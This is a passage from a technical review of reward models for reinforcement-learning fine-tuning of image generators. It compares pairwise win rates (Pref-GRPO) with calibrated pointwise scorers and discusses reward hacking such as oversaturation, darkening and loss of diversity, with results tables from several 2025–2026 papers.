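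A single overall quality score led to stronger color and contrast. The images were striking and scored well, but they no longer showed the garment's actual appearance. A list of pass-or-fail criteria led to smooth, washed-out fabric, probably because a blurred pattern contains no visible mistakes and so passes more criteria than a detailed pattern with a small error. Training was unstable when the judge had to list every error, because the lists varied widely between nearly identical images. Judging different aspects of the image separately reduced the hacking, but the model sometimes altered the background of the person's picture to resemble the one in the garment's picture.

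The first of these results matters most for the comparison with CLIP-based scorers, because it shows that direct scoring by a vision-language model can also increase saturation. On FLUX.1-dev, CLIP-based rewards oversaturated images, while vision-language rewards darkened them. Virtual try-on has a reference garment, so a color shift is an error there, though it may not be one for an open-ended prompt. In both settings, a generator rewarded for overall quality can raise its score by making images more striking.

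The safeguards that developers have added to current systems indicate which defects they encounter. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text in images that should have no text, and its training includes a direct check for such text. *WeLM-Image* (2026) similarly uses a text reward that penalizes any visible lettering when lettering doesn't suit the prompt.

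*WeLM-Image* describes a system with four separate vision-language rewards, for prompt match, aesthetics, lettering and "visual naturalness". The last checks for plastic or over-smoothed textures, small repeating patterns, local details that make no sense, and unrealistically uniform lighting. The developers probably trained it because the aesthetic reward didn't already catch these faults. So by late 2026, a production system that relied entirely on vision-language rewards still needed one specifically to prevent synthetic-looking images.

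Some drifts are difficult to catch in this way because each image can look fine on its own. A dark picture of a street may be a good picture of a street at night, so the problem appears only when the generator makes everything dark. For these failures, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* compares the generator's image with one that the frozen original model made for the same prompt. The drift toward darkness under UnifiedReward and the drift toward anime under the latent reward are both changes relative to the original model, so a judge that is shown one image at a time is unlikely to detect them.

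### Why variety shrinks under either kind of scorer

Aesthetic collapse also resists a change of scorer, and here there is a mathematical reason. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) points out that in standard GRPO the reward model scores each image without regard to the others in its group. Suppose that the possible images for a prompt fall into several distinct looks. Let $\bar r_k$ be the average score of look $k$ and $w_k$ the share of the generator's images that have it. The average reward is then

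$$\sum_k w_k\,\bar r_k$$

Because the shares must add up to 1, this sum is largest when the look with the highest average score has a share of 1, however small its lead. If photographs average 0.81 and watercolors 0.80, the generator gets the highest average reward by producing only photographs, even though people would be happy with either.

GRPO moves the generator toward a single look gradually. In each group, images in the leading look are slightly more likely to score above average and get a positive advantage, so that look becomes a little more common. The generator then makes fewer images in other looks and has fewer chances to reinforce them. The KL penalty works against this trend because a generator that has lost most of its original range is far from the reference model.

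The argument does not depend on how the reward model computes its scores. It holds for an encoder, a language model and even a perfectly accurate judge of individual images, as long as one look has a higher average score than the rest. Consistent with this, the PickScore run without a KL term in *Flow-GRPO* ended in a single style, and the images that Hong and colleagues obtained with ORM, a vision-language scorer, also became less diverse. A better scorer might change which look scores highest, or narrow the gap in average score so that the collapse takes longer.

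*DiverseGRPO* sorts the images for a prompt into clusters of similar pictures and adds a reward based on the size of each cluster, which encourages the generator to find new looks. An image's reward then depends partly on the other images in its group, which a scorer that evaluates one image at a time cannot take into account.

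## The case for replacing scores with pairwise win rates

Win rates, like the cluster bonus in *DiverseGRPO*, make an image's reward depend on the other images in its group, but they serve a different purpose. Wang and colleagues introduced them for text-to-image training in August 2025 to prevent the oversaturation and darkening seen in their baseline runs. They argue that the main problem is how GRPO handles nearly equal scores, and that a reward model's slight bias toward vivid color would do little harm if training did not exaggerate it. They therefore replaced scores with the results of comparisons between images.

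### How small gaps become large advantages

The images in a group share a prompt and, in these experiments, their starting noise, so they often look alike. A pointwise reward model tends to give them nearly the same score. An image's advantage is $\Delta r / \sigma_r$, where $\Delta r$ is its score minus the group's mean score and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. When $\sigma_r$ is close to zero, even a tiny $\Delta r$ can produce a large advantage. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

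Suppose a scorer gives four images 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282. The standard deviation is about 0.0007, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A second group, with scores of 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.36, gets the same advantages. A person might see no difference in quality between the images in the first group, while the best image in the second may be clearly better than the worst. The update still gives the two groups equal weight.

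Among images of equal quality, small gaps in score come mostly from the reward model's biases and random errors. HPSv2, for example, tends to favor saturated colors, so the most saturated of four otherwise equally good images will tend to get the largest advantage, and the generator will make such images more often. With raw scores, this pressure would ease as the remaining gains became smaller, but normalization prevents that. Wang and colleagues expect stable training on HPSv2 to end in moderately bright colors, but their run ended in extreme saturation across all images.

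They also compared when reward hacking appeared in the two baseline runs. It appeared earlier in the run trained on HPSv2, which gives the images in a group more similar scores than UnifiedReward does. They think the smaller spread is the likely reason. The theory predicts this order, but two scorers are a small sample, and these two differ in many other ways. HPSv2 gives typical images about 0.28 and UnifiedReward gives them about 3, so part of the difference in spread comes from the scorers' different scales, and normalization cancels that part.

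Wang and colleagues rejected two ways of limiting the damage by shrinking inflated advantages. Scaling down every advantage has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so the generator learns more slowly from good and bad signals alike. Increasing the standard deviation in the denominator makes training less responsive to real differences in quality. They also think the KL penalty in *Flow-GRPO* changes the training settings without removing the underlying cause.

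### From verdicts to advantages

Their method, Pref-GRPO, keeps GRPO's objective and changes only the reward. The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. It compares every pair of images in the group, which makes 28 comparisons for a group of 8. The win rate of image $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{b_i}{G-1}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and $b_i$ is how many of the other images lose to image $i$. The algorithm then normalizes the win rates into advantages just as it would normalize scores.

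A group of four images, A to D, requires six pairwise comparisons. Suppose the judge prefers A to each of the others, B to C and D, and C to D.

| Image | Beats | Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | D | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

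The judge's verdicts need not form a consistent ranking. If the judge had preferred D to B, there would be a cycle: B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Each of the three would have one win, a win rate of 0.33 and an advantage of −0.58, while A's advantage would be 1.73. That one change would turn B's advantage from positive to negative. In a group of 8, each verdict accounts for a seventh of an image's win rate, so a single mistake usually matters less.

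### Why win rates might resist reward hacking

Wang and colleagues expect win rates to spread the rewards in a group more widely. A judge that ranks the images consistently gives the best one a win rate of 1 and the worst a win rate of 0, however similar they look. For a group of 8, the standard deviation of the win rates is about 0.33 for every prompt, so the algorithm never divides by a number close to zero. They argue that this spread makes the advantages steadier and more informative.

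They also expect win rates to be less sensitive to noise, since only the order of the images counts. A small error in judging an image has no effect unless it reverses a comparison, and a large error can't raise the win rate above 1. Pointwise scores have no such limit. Suppose a scorer gives three images 0.280, 0.281 and 0.282 and badly overrates a fourth at 0.400. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, while the others get −0.60, −0.58 and −0.56, which nearly erases the differences among them. With win rates, the overrated image would still come first, but the other three would get −1.34, −0.45 and 0.45.

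Their remaining reason is that the reward model stands in for human judgment, and people looking at two similar pictures usually judge which is better without scoring either. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise states that human judgments of images are often more reliable as comparisons than as absolute scores. This fits what Kirstain and colleagues saw among their annotators. Wang and colleagues infer that a model comparing two images will also detect fine differences that separate scores miss, but this is less certain because a vision-language model may not have the difficulty with absolute ratings that people do.

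### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Pref-GRPO and compared the result with a version they trained on UnifiedReward's pointwise scores. They also trained a third version that combined win rates with a CLIP reward.

| FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 | 1.27 | 22.42 | 3.04 |
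| Trained on UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 | 1.38 | 22.88 | 3.14 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 | 1.44 | 23.02 | 3.26 |
| Pref-GRPO with CLIP | 70.02 | 71.26 | 6.44 | 1.41 | 22.86 | 3.18 |

Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher than the UnifiedReward run on UniGenBench. The largest gains were in text rendering (from 34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (from 32.05 to 44.09), which tests prompts with causes or contrasts. FLUX.1-dev had been weakest in these two categories. Differences in grammar and world knowledge were under a point and could be noise. The trained model still scored well below Qwen-Image, an open model that scored 78.81 without Pref-GRPO.

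The improvement on GenEval came largely from placing objects correctly, where the score rose from 21.25 to 26.00, and from giving each object the right color, where it rose from 49.50 to 57.25. The training prompts didn't come from GenEval, so the gains from Pref-GRPO evidently extend beyond prompts written in the style of UniGenBench.

Wang and colleagues also compared the Pref-GRPO and UnifiedReward runs at successive stages of training. Under Pref-GRPO, quality scores rose more gradually and the images kept improving, with no dominant dark style. This visual evidence matters more than the quality scores in the table, because all four scores also rose in the HPSv2 run that ended in oversaturation.

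Surprisingly, though, Pref-GRPO finished with a higher UnifiedReward score (3.26) than the generator trained to maximize that score (3.14). Illusory advantages could explain this if they pushed the pointwise run toward quirks that did not carry over to the test prompts. But UnifiedReward-Think comes from the same family of reward models as UnifiedReward, so the two may rank images similarly.

The change of judge also complicates the main comparison. UnifiedReward gave each image a score, whereas UnifiedReward-Think reasoned about two images before choosing one. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a better judge rather than from win rates. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this with another run, which turned UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates and reduced the dark style.

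Pref-GRPO also benefits from using more denoising steps to generate training images. Liu and colleagues had found 10 steps sufficient for Flow-GRPO. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of steps for Pref-GRPO from 16 to 25, its UniGenBench score rose from 68.12 to 69.46 and its GenEval score from 67.99 to 70.53. Using 30 steps brought no meaningful further gain on UniGenBench. With 16 steps, Pref-GRPO led the UnifiedReward run on GenEval by less than a point. Perhaps images generated in fewer steps are too rough to show the small differences that a pairwise comparison is meant to detect.

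### Win rates together with a CLIP reward

Wang and colleagues used the joint run to test whether win rates could make it safer to also train on a pointwise score. They chose CLIP as that score because it is a simple measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Adding it raised UniGenBench from 69.46 to 70.02 and GenEval from 70.53 to 71.26, but all four image-quality scores fell slightly. PickScore ended just below its level in the UnifiedReward run. The images showed no obvious reward hacking.

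Wang and colleagues conclude that win rates act as a regularizer, letting the generator learn from the CLIP score without over-optimizing it. CLIP does need regularizing, since the GenEval score collapsed when Ba and colleagues used a different method to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 on CLIP alone. The benefit of adding CLIP here is less certain, because the gain of 0.56 points on UniGenBench is not much larger than the 0.33-point difference between two reported scores for untrained FLUX.1-dev. The experiment also lacks a FLUX.1-dev run on CLIP alone, so it doesn't show how much reward hacking the win rates prevented.

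### Separate win rates for separate qualities

A single verdict on each pair doesn't show why an image won. An image that matches the prompt better but looks less attractive may lose the comparison and get no credit for the match. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) extended Pref-GRPO with a judge called UnifiedReward-Flex, which picks a winner on each of several qualities as well as overall.

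The judge always evaluates prompt match, visual quality and aesthetics, but it chooses detailed criteria under each heading to suit the prompt. It can also add headings, such as "Narrative & Interaction" for a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, to assess whether the picture showed a coherent scene of healing. UnifiedReward-Think uses a fixed checklist. Wang, Zang and colleagues first trained the new judge to imitate 90,000 sample evaluations of image and video pairs written by GPT-5.2. They then trained it further to favor evaluations that matched human annotators' verdicts and, when two evaluations were both correct, the one with better reasoning.

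During generator training, each image gets a win rate for each of the three standard qualities, and the algorithm averages them. The image also gets an overall win rate, which can reflect any headings the judge added. The algorithm normalizes the two numbers separately within the group and combines the resulting advantages:

$$\hat{A}^i = \alpha\,\hat{A}^i_{\mathrm{dim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}^i_{\mathrm{overall}}$$

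Here $\hat{A}^i_{\mathrm{dim}}$ comes from the average over the three qualities, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The best UniGenBench result came with $\alpha = 0.7$.

Wang, Zang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on several rewards, with groups of 9 images and no KL penalty. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on MMRB2, a test of how often a model picks the better of two images. A different model graded UniGenBench this time, so the scores are not directly comparable with those above.

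| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | Accuracy on MMRB2 (%) | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.39 | 62.18 |
| HPSv2 | 55.0 | 57.77 | 58.43 |
| PickScore | 57.6 | 58.63 | 58.76 |
| HPSv3 | 58.5 | 57.98 | 61.14 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 60.87 | 66.25 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 66.0 | 68.89 | 68.20 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 69.2 | 73.95 | 69.62 |

Training with UnifiedReward-Flex gave a UniGenBench score of 71.13 when the reward was the overall win rate alone. That is 2.24 points higher than with UnifiedReward-Think, probably because UnifiedReward-Flex is the better judge. Adding win rates for separate qualities to the reward raised the score by another 2.82 points.

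The table supports win rates, but the accuracy of the reward models could also explain the results. Generators trained with reward models that were more accurate on MMRB2 generally followed prompts better, with only PickScore and HPSv3 out of order on UniGenBench. The two judges at the bottom of the table, which were built to compare images, are also the most accurate, so their lead over UnifiedReward could come from better judgment, the switch to win rates, or both.

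Wang, Zang and colleagues also used the method on a stronger generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, and the overall score rose much less, from 78.93 to 81.54. Text rendering still improved greatly, from 55.75 to 69.54, while the scores for layout and for relationships between objects did not change.

In video generation, the method avoided the loss of motion seen with a pointwise reward. Training the video model Wan2.1 on VideoReward, a pairwise-trained scorer, lowered a benchmark's motion score from 58.6 to 41.6, possibly because videos with little movement contain fewer visible faults. The score rose to 70.8 with UnifiedReward-Flex but stayed almost level, at 58.3, with UnifiedReward-Think. The increase therefore seems to depend on the new judge, UnifiedReward-Flex, which can add a category for action and physics when it is relevant to a video.

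### Win rates without side-by-side judgment

*ETCHR* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) uses Pref-GRPO to train an image editor that helps another model answer questions about a picture. For example, the editor draws the route through a maze. Each edited image gets two scores between 0 and 1. One is the share of attempts in which the answering model answers correctly with the edited image, and the other is the share in which a judge decides that the edit contains the necessary information. The reward model's score is their average.

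The win rate then counts how many other edits in the group have a lower average. No model compares two edits directly, so *ETCHR* uses the win-rate formula without the human-like comparison that Wang and colleagues gave as one of its benefits. Ties are also likely when each score is based on only a few attempts, and neither image gets a win for a tie. With the editor's help, Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy across the test tasks rose from 55.95% to 60.77%. That gain also depends on an earlier stage of supervised training and on a check that rejects bad edits, so it can't be credited to win rates alone.

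*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) also compares the two kinds of reward, in long-form writing. Language models trained on pointwise scores from a language-model judge averaged 38.98 overall, while those trained on comparisons of every pair of answers averaged 46.25. A tournament, which compares answers in small groups and advances the better ones to the next round, added another 6.03 points with 25% fewer calls to the judge.

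## The case for better-calibrated pointwise scores

Win rates record the order of the images in a group but not the size of the differences. Suppose a reliable scorer gives three good images 4.5, 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5, and gives 2.0 to a fourth that shows a hand with six fingers. GRPO converts these scores to advantages of 0.67, 0.58, 0.48 and −1.73, so the update raises the probability of all three good images and sharply lowers that of the bad one. With win rates, the advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update would also lower the probability of the third image, even though it is almost as good as the first.

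The earlier example favored win rates, but its outlying score was a mistake. Which reward works better therefore depends on how accurate the scores are, and several research groups have kept pointwise scoring and tried to improve the scorer. Magnifying small gaps between scores does harm when the gaps come from random error or a bias toward vivid color, but it helps the generator learn when they reflect real differences in quality. These groups propose using a vision-language model that gives fine-grained scores on a calibrated scale, so that a given score represents about the same quality for any prompt.

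Pointwise scoring is also cheaper. A group of 24 images needs 24 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 276.

### What the older scorers miss

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the older scorers are crude. Each test item has one image and two captions, only one of them correct. A scorer passes if it gives the correct caption the higher score, so guessing would yield 50%. The image's beauty cannot influence the result because both captions are scored against the same image.

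| Scorer | Same things, rearranged (Winoground) | Spatial relations (CVBench) | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 | 89.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

HPSv2 and PickScore, the two CLIP-based scorers, performed at about chance level on object placement. HPSv2 was much better at detecting when a caption mentioned something absent from the image (91.9%). This fits the HPSv2 run on FLUX.1-dev, in which the texture and shape of objects improved while their number and placement got worse.

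The last row complicates the case for vision-language reward models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no training on human preferences, beat HPSv3, a specialized reward model, on all four tests. Su and colleagues asked Qwen whether each picture was a good image of its caption and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

Training on preferences seems to cause the damage. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model on human choices between images, it became worse at these tests. Changing fewer weights helped only slightly, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones did not help. When the score remained the probability of "yes" instead of coming from an added output layer, the model kept most of its original ability but predicted human choices about 2 points less accurately.

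Su and colleagues had more success when they added training pairs that match one image with two prompts. Two images for one prompt usually differ in both beauty and accuracy, so a scorer can learn to pick the prettier one. When the image is the same, the two options differ only in accuracy. Used as a reward for reinforcement learning, the resulting model improved GenEval results by an average of 5.5% and outperformed HPSv3. These results concern accuracy and prompt-following, not reward hacking.

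### Separate ratings in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

The pointwise approach has also been used in production. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, released in June 2026, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models into three reward models for image generation.

The alignment model checks whether the image matches the prompt, regardless of beauty. Its criteria, in order of priority, are the right objects in the right number, attributes such as color and size, spatial relations, and actions and poses. An image that fails the highest-priority criteria gets a low score even if it meets the others. The aesthetic model rates composition, lighting and texture. The portrait model rates faces, skin and hair, and it explicitly checks for wrong finger counts, distorted features and unnatural proportions.

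To train the aesthetic model, people rated individual images from 1 to 5 on quality and fidelity. Quality covered clarity, lighting, color balance, texture and consistency of style. Fidelity covered correct structure, physical consistency and the absence of artifacts such as unnatural smoothing. Because color balance is an explicit criterion, raters should penalize oversaturation, which they might not do in a quick choice between two pictures. Xu and colleagues also preferred images made using a scorer trained on such ratings to those made using a pairwise-trained scorer.

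The portrait model seems to directly address the malformed bodies that Hong and colleagues found with every reward they tried. But it also rewards facial attractiveness, which could push portraits toward one type of face.

On Qwen-Image-Bench, where a model trained on professional artists' ratings grades the images, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84. The largest gains were in creative generation (from 58.22 to 64.94) and real-world fidelity (from 47.54 to 51.83). Users of a public voting site also preferred the new model to the old one. These results make severe reward hacking in the finished model unlikely, but they don't show that the scoring method prevented it.

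The report's direct evidence on hacking, however, indicates that carefully collected ratings did not make these reward models safe to optimize without other restrictions. When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 denoising steps, reward hacking began within a few iterations, and they slowed it by training on fewer steps, not by changing the scorer. In another experiment, they left out classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. The reward scores rose steadily, but the generator gradually lost its ability to render artistic styles and depict well-known people.

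### Leaving out near-tied groups

Xu and colleagues also filter the prompts before training. The original generator makes a group of images for each candidate prompt, and the reward models score them. The prompt stays in the training set only if

$$\max_i R(x_0^i, c) - \min_i R(x_0^i, c) > \text{threshold}$$

where $R$ is the combined reward. Take the two groups that earlier received identical advantages, one with scores from 0.280 to 0.282 and the other with scores from 0.20 to 0.36. Their ranges are 0.002 and 0.16. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter would drop the first prompt and keep the second. It thus removes near-tied groups, the source of illusory advantages, without comparing any two images directly.

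The filter also avoids the drawback that Wang and colleagues saw in shrinking inflated advantages, because the remaining groups keep their full advantages. But it depends on a stable scale, since a single threshold for all prompts makes sense only if a given gap means about the same thing for each prompt.

The filter can still miss near-tied scores in two ways. It measures the range before training, and a group that starts out varied can become near-tied as the generator's images grow more alike. It also uses the combined reward, whereas the advantage calculation normalizes each reward separately. A prompt can therefore pass because its alignment scores differ widely, while normalization still magnifies tiny differences in its aesthetic scores. Xu and colleagues say the filter makes training more efficient, but they don't claim that it reduces reward hacking.

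A check during training would deal with the first weakness. *RubricRM* (2026) describes one for a reward model that itself learns through GRPO:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sigma_R < \sigma_{\mathrm{th}} \\ \hat{A}_i & \text{if } \sigma_R \ge \sigma_{\mathrm{th}} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\sigma_{\mathrm{th}}$ is a threshold. If the rewards are too close together, the group has no effect on the update. The stated reason is the same one Wang and colleagues gave for image generators. The rule isn't specific to reward models, so a developer could also apply it when training a generator.

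### Writing criteria before scoring

Filtering removes uninformative groups, but it cannot correct a score that overlooks a defect. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) attribute such oversights to scorers that rate an image without first working out what to check. Their Thinking Reward Model, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, first lists criteria for the prompt and image, typically 8 to 14. For the prompt "two blue cups to the left of a lamp", the list might have separate criteria for the number of cups, their color and their position.

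The model then marks each criterion as met or unmet, counting doubtful cases as unmet. It sums up the results for prompt alignment, aesthetics and technical quality, and gives a final score from 0 to 10. Serious problems that are not on the list can still lower the score. This may help avoid the failure seen in virtual try-on, where a plain pass-or-fail list rewarded blurred fabric.

The procedure and its training greatly reduced ties. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave both images the same score in 56.6% of pairs on the image-generation part of MMRB2, compared with 20.7% for the Thinking Reward Model. Among the pairs with different scores, the trained model agreed with people 67.9% of the time, ahead of HPSv3 (60.2%) and UnifiedReward (59.8%). Its accuracy was 63.9% with half credit for ties. Both figures are fairly close to the 66.0% scored by UnifiedReward-Think, the pairwise judge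 in Pref-GRPO, in the separate test by Wang, Zang and colleagues.

### How scores drift to the extremes

Bai and colleagues trained the Thinking Reward Model in two stages. It first learned to imitate about 48,000 annotated evaluations of generated and edited images. It then learned finer distinctions through reinforcement learning on about 4,000 pairs of images with a known winner. The model evaluated each image in a pair 8 times without seeing the other one, and was rewarded for evaluations that separated the two images correctly.

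Their first version took its reward from the Bradley–Terry model:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i^+ - s_j^- - m)/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i^+$ is the score from one evaluation of the better image, $s_j^-$ the score from one evaluation of the worse image, $m$ a margin, and $\tau$ sets how steeply the reward rises. The reward for each evaluation is the average of $M_{ij}$ over all evaluations of the other image.

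This reward always increases with the gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, with $m = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a gap of 0.2 earns 0.88 and a gap of 0.4 earns 0.98. The model therefore earns more by raising the better image's score and lowering the worse one's, even if it already ranks them correctly and they are nearly equal in quality. In training, the scores moved toward opposite ends of the scale, which Bai and colleagues call score polarization. A polarized scorer would be a poor reward for training a generator, because it would exaggerate slight differences and give the same extreme score to images that differ.

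They replaced the reward with an all-or-nothing rule. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average scores of the better and worse image over their 8 evaluations. An evaluation with score $s$ earns 1 if

$$s - \mu^- > m \ \text{(better image)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mu^+ - s > m \ \text{(worse image)}$$

and 0 otherwise. Suppose the worse image averages 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, the value they used for image generation. Scoring the better image 0.66 earns 1, and so does scoring it 0.95, so nothing is gained by going further. Once all 16 evaluations clear the margin, they have equal rewards and therefore zero advantage, and the pair stops pulling the scores apart. For image editing, the margin was 0, which requires only the right order.

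Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, independently found the same problem in reward models for text. They tried five rewards for learning from pairs, and the one based on Bradley–Terry probabilities kept pushing the scores further apart until training collapsed. Comparing each score with the other group's average was among the most stable methods and gave the best overall accuracy. They attribute the spread partly to GRPO's normalization, which can widen the gaps between scores again at each update.

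These findings may not extend to HPSv2 and PickScore, whose training loss uses the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two images. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the score gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so disagreement among people limits the gap. Without the logarithm, the average reward is $0.3 + 0.4P$, where $P$ is the model's probability that the first image wins, and it keeps rising as the gap widens. But if each pair has only one recorded verdict, the logarithmic loss also keeps falling as the gap widens in the recorded winner's favor.

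### Spread within groups

If better scores prevent illusory advantages, the scores in a group should stay well separated during training. Bai and colleagues tested this in image editing, where a model changes an existing picture according to an instruction. They trained the editor SenseNova-U1.5 once with the Thinking Reward Model and once with EditScore-72B, a reward model eight times as large. By step 300, the standard deviation of rewards within groups had fallen by 14.9% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 50.5% with EditScore-72B.

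The result is relevant to the mechanism that Wang and colleagues proposed, because a larger standard deviation means less magnification, but it does not measure reward hacking. Random errors in a scorer would also spread out its scores. The extra spread also made little difference to the final scores, with the two trained editors scoring 4.52 and 4.51 on the ImgEdit benchmark.

The evidence for image generation consists of benchmark gains and example pictures. Training with the Thinking Reward Model raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.73 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's from 0.66 to 0.72. On TIIF, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions, FLUX.1-dev's score for short prompts rose from 70.84 to 77.60. The GenEval gain for FLUX.1-dev is similar to the gain of about 0.076 from Pref-GRPO, which uses pairwise rewards, but the two experiments differed in many other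 ways.

None of these runs used a KL penalty, which makes the gains more impressive. But prompt-following also improved in the UnifiedReward run whose images turned dark, so higher GenEval and TIIF scores do not rule out a drift in style.

### Training on scores and gaps together

The margin rule stops rewarding a gap once it is large enough. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and penalizes a gap that is larger than the one people reported.

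Their annotators rate each image on prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They can consult 15 to 20 example images for every whole-number score on each quality. They then compare images for the same prompt that received similar scores, and move them half a point apart if they can see a difference. These comparisons help calibrate the scores, although the finished reward model scores one image at a time. *WeLM-Image* describes a similar way to turn comparisons into scores for selecting training images, in which pairwise judgments produce rankings and a scorer learns from the rankings.

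Let $\hat s_w$ and $\hat s_l$ be the human scores of the better and worse image, and $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ the reward model's expected scores. In simplified form, the model earns one reward for matching each score and another for matching the gap:

$$r_{\mathrm{score}} = 1 - \frac{|\mu - \hat s|}{4} \qquad r_{\mathrm{gap}} = 1 - \frac{|(\mu_w - \mu_l) - (\hat s_w - \hat s_l)|}{4}$$

The 4 is the length of the 1-to-5 scale. Suppose people gave two images 4.0 and 3.5, and the model gives them 4.8 and 2.5. The order is right, and the Bradley–Terry loss would be lower than for an exact match because the predicted gap is wider. Here the rewards are only 0.80 and 0.75 for the two scores and 0.55 for the gap, whereas an exact match would get 1 for each. Jin and colleagues also add loss terms that adjust the predicted scores and gaps directly.

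A 27-billion-parameter model learns this way and reasons in writing before it scores. A 9-billion-parameter model then learns to reproduce the larger model's probability for each score without the reasoning. The smaller model answers with a single token instead of writing about 750 tokens of reasoning, so it needs much less compute when called repeatedly during training.

On the developers' own test set, the large model matched human judgments on 89.6% of pairs and the small one on 88.6%. The large model reached only 81.4% with ordinary supervised training and 86.0% with GRPO without the added loss terms. The correlation between its scores and human scores also rose, from 0.65 with supervised training to 0.76. These results measure accuracy on existing images.

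Jin and colleagues also used the small model to train a generator. Professional annotators compared images from before and after training for 400 prompts, and the share preferring the new image was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share preferring the old one. The generator had not hacked its reward by the test in *Correlated Proxies*, because quality had not fallen below its starting level. But quality could have peaked earlier and begun to decline, which a single comparison would not show. The researchers also trained the generator directly on the reward's gradient, as in DRaFT, instead of using GRPO, so the result doesn't show how Z-Reward's scores would behave under group normalization.

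### Do larger reward models resist hacking?

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for better scorers in *RewardDance*, reporting that large reward models resolve reward hacking. They trained vision-language reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to improve two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. People then checked whether the images showed the main elements of their prompts. The table gives the results of this check and each reward model's accuracy on pairs from public collections that it had not trained on.

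| Reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs (%) | FLUX.1-dev, prompt match | Seedream 3.0, prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models clearly led to better prompt-following, especially on Seedream. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs predicted this improvement better than accuracy on pairs resembling the training data, on which the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 2-billion-parameter one. This makes sense because reinforcement learning pushes a generator toward images that the reward model has rarely seen.

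Wu and colleagues base their claim about hacking on a different measurement, how much the rewards varied over windows of 1,000 training iterations. The variation nearly disappeared late in training with the two smallest reward models but stayed high with the largest. They interpret low variation as a sign that the generator has settled on uniform, high-scoring images.

That is a plausible warning sign, but it can have other causes. A small model's scores may bunch together near the top of its range while the images still differ, and a large model may use more of its range. The human ratings also do not show that the small models were hacked, since both generators matched their prompts better after training with the 1-billion model than before. People rated only how well the images matched the prompts, so their ratings would not have captured any drift in color or style. As with Z-Reward,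 training followed the reward's gradient and used no group normalization.

A reward model can become better at choosing between images without becoming better calibrated. When Jin and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model with the RewardDance method instead of ordinary supervised training, its accuracy on pairs rose from 74.6% to 78.2%, but its correlation with human scores fell slightly, from 0.530 to 0.518.

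RewardDance is also an imperfect example of pointwise scoring, because its main version shows the reward model a reference image for the same prompt alongside the new image. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. Wu and colleagues also tested a pointwise version of the 8-billion-parameter model. It raised FLUX.1-dev's prompt-match score from 67.0 to 71.6, and adding the reference image raised the score to 73.0. On Seedream, the pointwise version reached 81.0 and the version with a reference reached 81.6. Most of the improvement on both generators came without showing the reward model a second image.

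## The case for combining several rewards

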